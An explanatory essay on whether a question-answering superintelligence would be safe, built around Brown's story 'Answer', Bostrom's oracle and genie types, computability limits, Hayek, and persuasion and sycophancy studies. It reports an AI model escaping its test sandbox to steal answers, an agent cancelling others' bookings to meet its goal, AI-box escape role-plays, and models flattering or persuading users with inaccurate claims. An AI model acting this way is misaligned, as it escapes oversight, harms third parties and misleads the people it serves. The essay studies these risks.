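# Would a superintelligent machine that can answer any question be safe to switch on?

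## What is the fable of the first question, and what does it claim?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of intellectual tasks. It was long found mostly in fiction, but many of the largest AI organisations now hope to build a machine of roughly human ability within the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after that. One proposal for keeping a superintelligence safe is to restrict it to answering questions. A very short story from 1954 describes such a machine and what happens when its builders ask it something.

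*Answer* is a story of about 250 words by the American mystery and science fiction writer Fredric Brown, first published in his collection *Angels and Spaceships* (1954). An engineer called Dwar Ev solders the last connection in a circuit that will link the computers of all ninety-six billion populated planets in the universe and combine the knowledge of every galaxy. He throws the switch while trillions of people watch on television. His colleague Dwar Reyn then asks the first question, which no single machine has been able to answer, "Is there a God?" The machine replies without hesitation, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

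Many people know the tale only as a joke. Alwyn Scott recalled it that way in 2000, in a book review excerpted on the web page *Inventing Gods*. His version is set in the days of the first computers. Engineers ask the most powerful machine ever conceived the same question, and after several minutes of clicking it produces a card that reads "There is now." *Yes, now there is a god!*, an online message, corrects a reviewer who had called the tale an ancient joke from the punch-card era, and credits Brown. If Scott had the period right, the joke could be older than the story, but he was writing from memory some fifty years later, so his account isn't proof. Neither joke includes a switch or lightning, and nobody gets hurt in either.

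The physicist Stephen Hawking told a version with the lightning in June 2014. In Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, the comedian John Oliver asked him what a robot could do that Oliver couldn't fight by unplugging it. Hawking replied that scientists had built an intelligent computer and asked it whether there was a God. The computer said "There is now", and a bolt of lightning struck the plug, so nobody could turn it off. This version omits the ninety-six billion planets and the dead engineer but keeps the part relevant to Oliver's question. It doesn't explain how a computer would stop a person from pulling out its plug.

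Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) starts from a similar idea but takes it in the opposite direction. In 2061 two drunken attendants of Multivac, a miles-long computer that adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it fast enough, bet five dollars on whether anyone will ever reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe. Multivac prints that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over the next ten trillion years people ask its successors the same question and get the same reply. The machines steer their ships, cure old age and build a new world for human bodies when the Sun becomes a nova. Eventually each machine designs the next without human involvement. After the stars have died and the last human mind has merged with the final machine, it works out how to reverse entropy and does so with the words "Let there be light."

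Asimov's machine ends up at least as godlike as Brown's and just as far beyond human control, but it is kind throughout. Nothing about pooling the world's knowledge determines which ending would follow. Each author chose his own, so neither story is evidence about real machines, however often people repeat it. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) make a more modest use of such stories. They read the tales of King Midas, the golem and the sorcerer's apprentice as warnings about the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. It is fair to use a story this way, as a reason to check something. *Answer* fits their pattern rather badly, because nobody in it makes a wish and the machine understands the question perfectly well.

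### Five claims in one page

Brown's ending depends on five separate claims, and he moves so fast that they are easy to take for one:

1. Joining all the machines creates something new, with abilities that none of them had alone.
2. The new machine can answer any question.
3. It has aims of its own.
4. It gains power over everyone at once.
5. Nobody can stop it afterwards.

Any of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, a machine might know a great deal and have no aims, and a government might hold supreme power without a computer. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of them need more exact terms than Brown had.

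Genewein and colleagues take seriously the idea that joined machines could amount to something new. They count large collectives of AI agents among four possible routes to superintelligence, and they allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They leave open how much various obstacles would slow any of the four. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system about as able as the median human at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by their definition, must beat large groups of experts at virtually everything people do or take an interest in. For example, it must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and perhaps do so ten times faster.

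The date matters because, without it, "the experts" might use newer tools and enough time to build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then no machine could ever outdo them. Under this description, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't count as superintelligent because each surpasses people in only one domain. A system would count if it could do the work of an entire research field better than the field does, and could do the same in law, engineering and nearly everything else.

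Brown's machine answers exactly one question, and nobody in the room can check the answer. The answer is also odd, because throwing the switch made it true. Answering *any* question would be much harder. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation limit every computer.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

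Dwar Ev and Dwar Reyn think they have built an oracle, an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this one of several "castes" of powerful AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace describes these castes in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book. Others include the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and the sovereign, which acts in the world on its own to pursue possibly long-term aims.

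Everyday machines roughly illustrate the difference between the castes. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is the pocket calculator. A reader in the guide's discussion suggested industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns. Grace points out that even an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world would count as a sovereign. She suggests that the castes differ in how far the system acts on a set of preferences and how much say people keep in what it does.

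Bostrom calls the line between genie and sovereign a fine one. A genie ordered to keep a hospital running for ten years would have to make nearly all of its own decisions, as a sovereign does. He also thinks each caste could more or less imitate the others, so they differ as approaches to the problem of control rather than in what they could ultimately do.

Bostrom argues that builders who plan to lock a genie away from the physical world might do better to give it less access in the first place and ask for blueprints instead of actions. Such an oracle seems cautious, but its owner can misuse it even if it works perfectly, and its answers can do harm through the people who act on them. Bostrom doesn't think the ranking of the castes by safety is obvious, partly because some of them leave a great deal depending on a single human.

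Whether a machine has aims of its own is a separate question from whether it can act directly on the world. An agent is a system that chooses its outputs to bring about some outcome. Raghavan and Schneier describe an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Genies and sovereigns are agents more or less by definition. An oracle might be an agent that can act only through its answers, or it might be a tool that isn't trying to bring about any outcome. People disagree about whether a very capable oracle could be just a tool.

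The gym booking is also a small case of misalignment, which means that a system pursues outcomes other than those its makers and users intend. Raghavan and Schneier report a more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model broke out onto the open internet and into another company to steal the answers, and it completed the test. A calculator that gives a wrong sum is faulty but not misaligned, because it isn't pursuing any outcome.

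These incidents are better evidence on the question of aims than anything in Brown, but they fall well short of showing a machine with a project of its own. In each, a person set the task, and the system completed it by means the person would have forbidden. Raghavan and Schneier call such systems genies because they grant a wish as worded. Bostrom uses the word more neutrally, and would like a genie that tried to work out what its user meant.

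*Answer* contains less evidence that the machine has aims than most readers remember. Brown describes no means by which it could act except a voice, and he never writes that it sent the lightning. Readers infer that, and also that the machine must want to stay on. In Bostrom's terms, the engineers set out to build an oracle and got a sovereign, but the story doesn't show how this happened.

### Supreme power and a single switch

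To win, a machine that can act would still need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and take control of the world. Clear examples from history are hard to find. In the discussion beneath Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier part of the same guide, a reader named Joshua Fox proposed the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb, when it might have attacked Soviet cities and then kept producing bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another reader doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe.

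Fox also cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which a few hundred men began. Other readers replied that disease had greatly helped the Spanish and that many local rebels had joined them. These are forum comments, not historical research, but they show how much a conquest depends on besides superior weapons. Brown's machine needs no allies, and the lightning comes only a few seconds after its first word.

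A lead of that kind, if it lasted, could produce a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. It need not be a machine or a tyranny, and a democratic world republic would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Brown's engineers have wired in every populated planet, which leaves no rival and no second machine that anyone could turn to for help.

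The claim that nobody can stop the machine could be true even if the machine weren't very powerful. Oliver assumed one robot with one plug when he questioned Hawking. But Genewein and colleagues list among the advantages of digital systems that they can move between computers, and that anyone with access can copy them exactly, memory included. A system with copies in many places might be hard to switch off even if it ruled nothing. People can also come to need a machine too much to give it up, as Asimov's characters do long before their machine has any godlike powers. Brown's network spans the universe but is, if anything, unusually easy to stop by comparison, because it has a single switch with an engineer standing next to it.

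## Could any machine answer every question?

Of the five claims in Brown's ending, only the claim that the machine can answer any question is mathematical, and taken literally, it is false.

### A question that defeats every program

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts upwards until it passes 100 will stop, but one that counts upwards until it finds an even number ending in 7 never will. The halting problem is to find a single method that takes any program, together with its input, and always reports correctly whether the program will stop. In 1936, Alan Turing proved a version of the result that no program can do this. The proof begins by assuming that such a program exists.

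1. Call the supposed program H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build a second program, D. D takes the text of some program P and asks H what P would do with its own text as input. This isn't as odd as it sounds, since a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.
3. D then does the opposite of what H printed. If H printed "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H printed "runs forever", D stops at once.
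4. Now run D on its own text. If H prints "stops", D runs forever. If H prints "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

Extra speed or intelligence wouldn't help, because the argument applies however H works. A programmer could add a special case to H for D, but that makes a new program, and the same recipe produces a new D on which it fails. A program can avoid mistakes by sometimes declining to answer, as Asimov's Multivac did, but then it doesn't answer every question.

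The theorem does not cover programs with a fixed amount of memory. Such a program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a larger machine could in principle watch it until one or the other happened. In practice the wait could be hopelessly long, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. Nor does the theorem show that any particular question is unanswerable. Mathematicians know how to write a program that searches for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and stops if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until November 2026, when a proof of the hypothesis showed that it won't.

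### A device inside the universe it predicts

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and so could see the future as plainly as the past. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved that Laplace was wrong in one limited sense. Even if the universe were deterministic, it couldn't contain a device that reliably predicted everything about it.

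Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of time. Wolpert defines a device as a pair of functions on U. The first, X, gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it has to answer. The second, Y, gives its answer, either yes (+1) or no (−1), and each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ be any variable with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?", meaning that in every history where X = x, Y is +1 exactly when Γ = γ. This test is lenient. Wolpert (2017) notes in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that a device gets credit even if it is right by accident.

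Every device fails the test for at least one variable Γ, namely its own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no, which is impossible.

Wolpert gives that apparent trick question a physical form. In his example, a computer must answer at eleven o'clock a question about the state of the universe at noon. The laws of physics determine which noon states follow from the eleven o'clock states in which the computer is answering yes. The computer is then asked whether the universe at noon will be *outside* that set of noon states. Either answer is wrong, because the universe will be inside the set if the computer answers yes and outside it if the computer answers no.

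This happens even if nobody hears the answer or acts on it, although forecasts that people do act on cause other problems. The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It holds in a finite universe, and even if the programmers have entered the correct answer beforehand. Building a second device to cover the first one's blind spot doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device with its own blind spot. Connecting the computers of ninety-six billion planets fails for the same reason.

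Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur alongside any setup of the other. Roughly, neither controls how the other is set up. In his example, somebody asks Bob whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at a certain moment, and asks Alice whether Bob will *not* be thinking "yes" at that moment. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. One device might still be able to infer the other, but in any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

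These theorems concern guaranteed correctness, and the one about pairs places almost no limit on devices that are allowed to make errors. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. He described two distinguishable devices that could each infer the other with an accuracy as close to 1 as he liked. The limit is strong again if the two devices' setups are statistically independent. If each device also has two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. For example, each device might always answer one question about the other correctly and only guess at the opposite question.

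Wolpert concedes that his limits are often irrelevant, since people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any single variable there could be a device that infers it. The limits also give people little hope of outwitting a superintelligence, which could beat them by predicting their actions correctly 99 times in 100, without any guarantee of being right every time.

### Chaos, missing measurements and cost

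Ordinary obstacles would probably limit a real machine long before Wolpert's theorems did. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

Some measurements are impossible. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025) gives the example of a huge electromagnetic pulse that will reach the Earth in two days and destroy all life. Nothing travels faster than the pulse, so no warning can get here first. No one can determine the exact state of even a box of gas, because it has too many particles and their state is too delicate, though predicting the pressure on the walls is easy.

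Other answers would take too much computation to find. Checking every subset of 300 items would take about 10^90 steps, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Genewein and colleagues list limits of this kind alongside the speed of light, the energy that computing uses and the time that real experiments take. They note that limits on the number of steps often apply only to the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. We also can't tell from their list whether a superintelligence could, say, cure ageing.

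There are also questions that facts don't settle. Two people could agree about every consequence of building a sea wall and still disagree about whether to build it, because one of them cares more about the people who will live there in 2100. The same difficulty arises with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that Genewein and colleagues treat as the upper limit of machine intelligence. No computer could run AIXI in full, but no agent would do better on average across all the environments a computer could simulate. Somebody still has to specify what counts as a reward, and how much a reward today is worth compared with one in the distant future. Genewein and colleagues write that this trade-off has no unique best solution for tasks with no fixed end.

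Some philosophers think there are moral facts. If they are right, a machine might discover them, but people would still have no agreed way to check its answer.

### Can one system hold what everybody knows?

Brown's engineers assume that the knowledge of every galaxy is already stored in computers and only needs to be combined. The economist Friedrich Hayek disputed a similar assumption in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy.

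Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) set out Hayek's answer in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much of the knowledge behind good decisions concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a lorry about to drive home half empty, or spare stock that could cover a gap in supplies. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who often can't put it into words, and it goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions. Prices link those decisions. When tin runs short, its price rises, and people who use tin use less of it without needing to know why.

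Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case in two ways. It can turn unspoken skill into data that anyone can copy, for instance by learning from transcripts of experienced people at work. It also increases the amount of information that one decision-maker can take in and act on. They model a company with a headquarters and N local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working alone can realise a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. Headquarters can keep track of K cafés at a time. As long as local knowledge can't leave a manager's head, the managers should own the cafés. Once it can, central ownership is sure to produce more value if

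λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only ten of them, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by about twelve to meet this condition. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough.

Their examples from business predate today's AI. In the 1980s each Mrs. Fields Cookies shop got instructions from a computer system at headquarters on when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", as co-founder Debbi Fields put it. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. Evidently some local knowledge was easier to record than Hayek supposed. But each company planned only its own business and bought its flour and lorries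 at market prices, so neither example comes close to showing that one system could plan an economy.

Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could just as well flow outwards, from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, headquarters often holds the unspoken knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the local routine is already in a manual. If AI supplied headquarters' skills, a café owner might not need the franchise. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm.

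The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) raised a more basic difficulty in a commentary also published in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work*. Hayek wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and if he was right, not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. But Acemoglu thought AI posed a deeper challenge to Hayek, because the companies leading its development are in the business of centralising information.

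Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will stay local. AI does worse on rare cases with little data, and on people with unusual tastes. Distance is another limit. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Brown's network would be far slower, since light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from Andromeda, one of the nearer galaxies.

In their model, central ownership also gives people less reason to acquire knowledge. A café manager learns her neighbourhood's tastes partly because that knowledge would earn her something if she and the franchise fell out. If headquarters owns the café, she has less reason to learn anything worth recording. A central system could probably hold far more than Hayek thought possible, but it would have to keep gathering new knowledge from people with less and less reason to acquire it.

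### What AI could answer in late 2026

None of these limits stopped AI from answering a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, and those zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed.

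The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, and other programs checked the proof itself. Two Lean organisations certified the result the next day.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had appeared in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

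Progress had been very quick. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had produced a new partial result but couldn't resolve the hypothesis. Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed, using sixty subordinate copies of itself to check them, and Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis. He may well have been right about those approaches, but an approach that worked was found three months later.

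Forecasting has changed almost as fast. Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, compares AI systems with professional forecasters. It titled its report on the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and its report on the second "Pros Maintain Clear Lead". Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute has reported new results from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The results suggest that AI systems are closing the gap with superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

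AI systems are still bad at improving on a market price. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a market in which people bet on the outcome. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scores, reports that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters would have scored better by copying the price they saw. None of the other 85 demonstrably beat it. Hayek would have expected this, because the price already combines what many people know.

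### Being better is enough

A machine that can't answer many questions could still be dangerous if it had a large advantage on the few that decide a conflict. Chaos, missing measurements and the halting problem limit people at least as much as machines, so these limits don't protect people from machines. Similarly, neither chess programs nor people can examine every possible game, yet the best programs beat every human player.

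In computer security, for example, an argument much like Turing's shows that no program can find every flaw in every other program, but an attacker needs only one. Genewein and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which an AI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let somebody with limited access to a computer gain more control over it, so the same list would have been very valuable to an attacker.

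Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggests instead that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That limit would be only mildly reassuring, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked and can check a good deal of AI research, so AI might still become very good at both.

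## How could a machine do harm if all it does is answer?

Suppose engineers keep a superintelligence in a sealed room with no network connection and no robots, and its only output is printed answers to the questions people type in. In *Thinking inside the box*, the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that this kind of machine, called an oracle, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The restriction stops the machine from acting directly, but people ask questions so that they can act on the answers. A machine with flawed goals could use its answers to steer people. Even a machine with no goals could give somebody an answer that leads to disaster.

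### True answers that are dangerous to have

Early in 1939 physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split, but not how many neutrons it released when it did. If it released enough to split further nuclei, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw this and asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep any results private. Joliot-Curie's group published its measurement in April, an honest answer to an ordinary physics question. The figure was somewhat too high, but the group was right that there were enough neutrons to split further nuclei. Within about a year Germany, Britain and the United States were all looking into uranium weapons.

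An oracle could answer questions like that one much faster, perhaps with no one like Szilard to object. Armstrong and colleagues say that among the riskiest questions to ask are those whose answers would give one person or group an extreme advantage, such as how to make a weapon or take over a government.

Refusing to answer obviously dangerous questions would help, but many dangerous questions have innocent uses. If somebody asks for a list of software flaws, the oracle may be unable to tell whether it is talking to the software's makers or to a thief.

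### One oracle, two users

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, tested on a small scale how answers could help someone do harm. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. Then they wrote that a coworker was probably going to try to make them unhappy, and asked what to look out for. Claude listed tactics such as correcting somebody in public over small things. A bully could get the same list by posing as the victim.

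They then asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. Claude replied that this was impossible, but that advice written from the target's point of view, such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague, would come close. Such advice might be enough, or it might give a real victim less help than she needed.

To find out whether a clever enough AI could avoid the problem, Mattsson and colleagues turned it into a game between a defender and an attacker. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Both players can do only limited amounts of computation, and the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. The AI can compute much more and gives advice. They proved that three conditions can't all hold:

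1. The AI always gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
3. The advice is public, so both players get all of it.

The proof relies on the fact that, in almost every zero-sum game, anyone who has one player's best strategy can find the other's by solving a set of simultaneous equations. This is much easier than working out either strategy from nothing, which can be very hard in a large game. Advice that fully solves the defender's problem therefore solves most of the attacker's as well.

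One of the games in the paper is like an attack on two guarded gates, left and right. The guards at the two gates have different strengths, and the attacker has exactly half their total strength. The attacker picks one gate. The stronger side wins and scores 1, and the loser scores −1. The defender wins ties at the right gate, and a coin toss settles ties at the left.

The defender wants to split her guards into two teams of exactly equal strength. If their strengths are 3, 4, 5 and 6, this is easy, because 3 + 6 = 4 + 5. With hundreds of guards, it can be extremely hard to find out whether an equal split exists. If she can't find one, the best she can guarantee is an average score of 0. Suppose an oracle publishes an equal split. If she uses it two thirds of the time, and otherwise puts more strength on the left, she can guarantee an average of 1/3. But the attacker has read the same answer,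 so he knows that he should choose the left gate two thirds of the time. If he had kept choosing the gates equally often, she could have averaged 1/2.

Public advice still leaves the defender better off in that game, but it doesn't help her in another of the paper's examples. She and another player each search one of two places for treasure, and split it if they both pick the right one. With no advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages three quarters. If it tells both players, they go to the same place and each still gets half.

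Sometimes an oracle can do better by withholding facts. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which some facts are useful only to the defender and others only to the attacker. If the oracle reveals everything, neither gains on average, but revealing only the facts useful to the defender raises her average from 1/2 to 3/4.

An oracle's silence can also reveal harmful information. In one game that isn't zero-sum, a defender may be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes only a minor attack. Then the game adds an oracle that both players know about, which is designed to help the defender and can publicly prove her strength. Whenever she is strong, the oracle announces it and the attacker doesn't attack. Whenever the oracle is silent, the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack. Adding the oracle lowers the defender's average score from 2 to −3.5.

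Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because "helpful" and "harmful" have exact meanings there, but they don't claim that most of life is zero-sum. Their theorem also rules out only *maximal* help. An oracle that gave somewhat less help might withhold a good deal from attackers, though Mattsson and colleagues expect competition between AI companies to discourage building one.

The other option is to check who is asking. AI companies already at first offer some of their strongest models only to approved organisations. An oracle could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer. But an attacker can invent a story, or behave well for months, if the answer is worth the trouble.

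### Plans with costs that nobody asked about

In the 1920s refrigerators ran on gases that could poison or burn people. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues looked for a gas that did neither and soon found one, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). Midgley demonstrated its safety by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it. The answer met every requirement in the question and passed every test anyone thought of. In 1974 two other chemists worked out that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, but the ozone over Antarctica probably won't recover fully until the 2060s.

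Midgley didn't know that the refrigerant he developed would damage the ozone layer, and neither did the people who bought the refrigerators. An oracle might know about a harm like that and still not mention it, if it took the question literally. Its plans could also be far harder to understand than a new gas, which would make harmful side effects easier to miss.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish questions about what would happen in certain circumstances (predictions) from questions about how to bring something about (problems). They consider predictions much safer because a prediction only has to be accurate, although some predictions change the outcome they describe. A solution to a problem has to satisfy all the wishes that the asker didn't think to mention, and nobody could list them all. For example, somebody who asks for a cure for cancer also wants the patients to survive it, and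 doesn't want the factory that makes it to pollute the rivers.

People can use predictions to check solutions. Midgley could have asked an oracle for a refrigerant and then asked what would happen if every home in the world had a refrigerator full of it. That would have been much better than what he did, but the check still depends on asking about the right consequences. "What would happen?" has endless true answers, and the oracle would need a good idea of what people care about to pick out the ones worth mentioning.

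### Answers that move the listener

An oracle could also slant its answers because it had its own aims, because its owner told it to, or because its training rewarded answers that people liked. If a city asked which of two flood barriers to build, the machine could make either one look like the obvious choice by selecting which ten of forty true facts to mention. In role-played conversations between a confined AI and its guard, some of the people playing the guard agreed to let the AI out.

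Experiments on political opinions provide much better evidence. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people moved 9.4 points towards the model's side in the average set-up. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed.

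Facts, or things that looked like facts, made more difference to an AI model's persuasiveness than tailoring its arguments to each listener or training it with more computing power. The most persuasive of eight instructions told the model to supply plenty of information, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving the models personal information to tailor their arguments, which many people have worried about, added less than half a point on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

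Many of the extra claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims, and 81% were more accurate than not. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to supply information and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across all set-ups.

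The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of packing in so many claims. The builders of an oracle might therefore make its answers less true just by rewarding it for convincing people, even if they never trained it to lie.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders they could find, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public.

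Most of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly change how persuasive they were. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. This suggests that limiting an oracle to short answers would be an easy precaution.

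Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Talking with an AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to talk with an AI about a real petition, which they could then sign with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly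 from people who already supported the cause.

Shopping may be easier to influence than politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose books under five arrangements for promoting sponsored titles. Depending on the arrangement, between 22.4% and 61.1% chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random.

### Answers that please the listener

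A machine can also mislead people by agreeing with them. The Decoder describes a case where someone asked whether it had been all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and faulted the park.

That exchange comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter people and agree with them too readily. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from an online forum. Readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

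The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

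These experiments didn't include a neutral model. They show that praise and criticism have different effects, which isn't very surprising, but not whether people would have been better off asking nobody. The comparison with human behaviour also relies partly on a forum where people go to be criticised, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges.

The finding about trust matters most for an oracle. If people prefer machines that agree with them, and companies train machines on what people prefer, flattery will tend to increase even if nobody plans it. A president who asks whether his war is going well might get the answer he hopes for, whether or not it is true.

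### Can people just ignore the advice?

There is a good case that the danger from persuasion is modest. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with no one. Maier and colleagues thought the forum in Cheng's study made people look too argumentative, so they gave the human and AI advisers similar instructions. The AI still endorsed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People also rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy.

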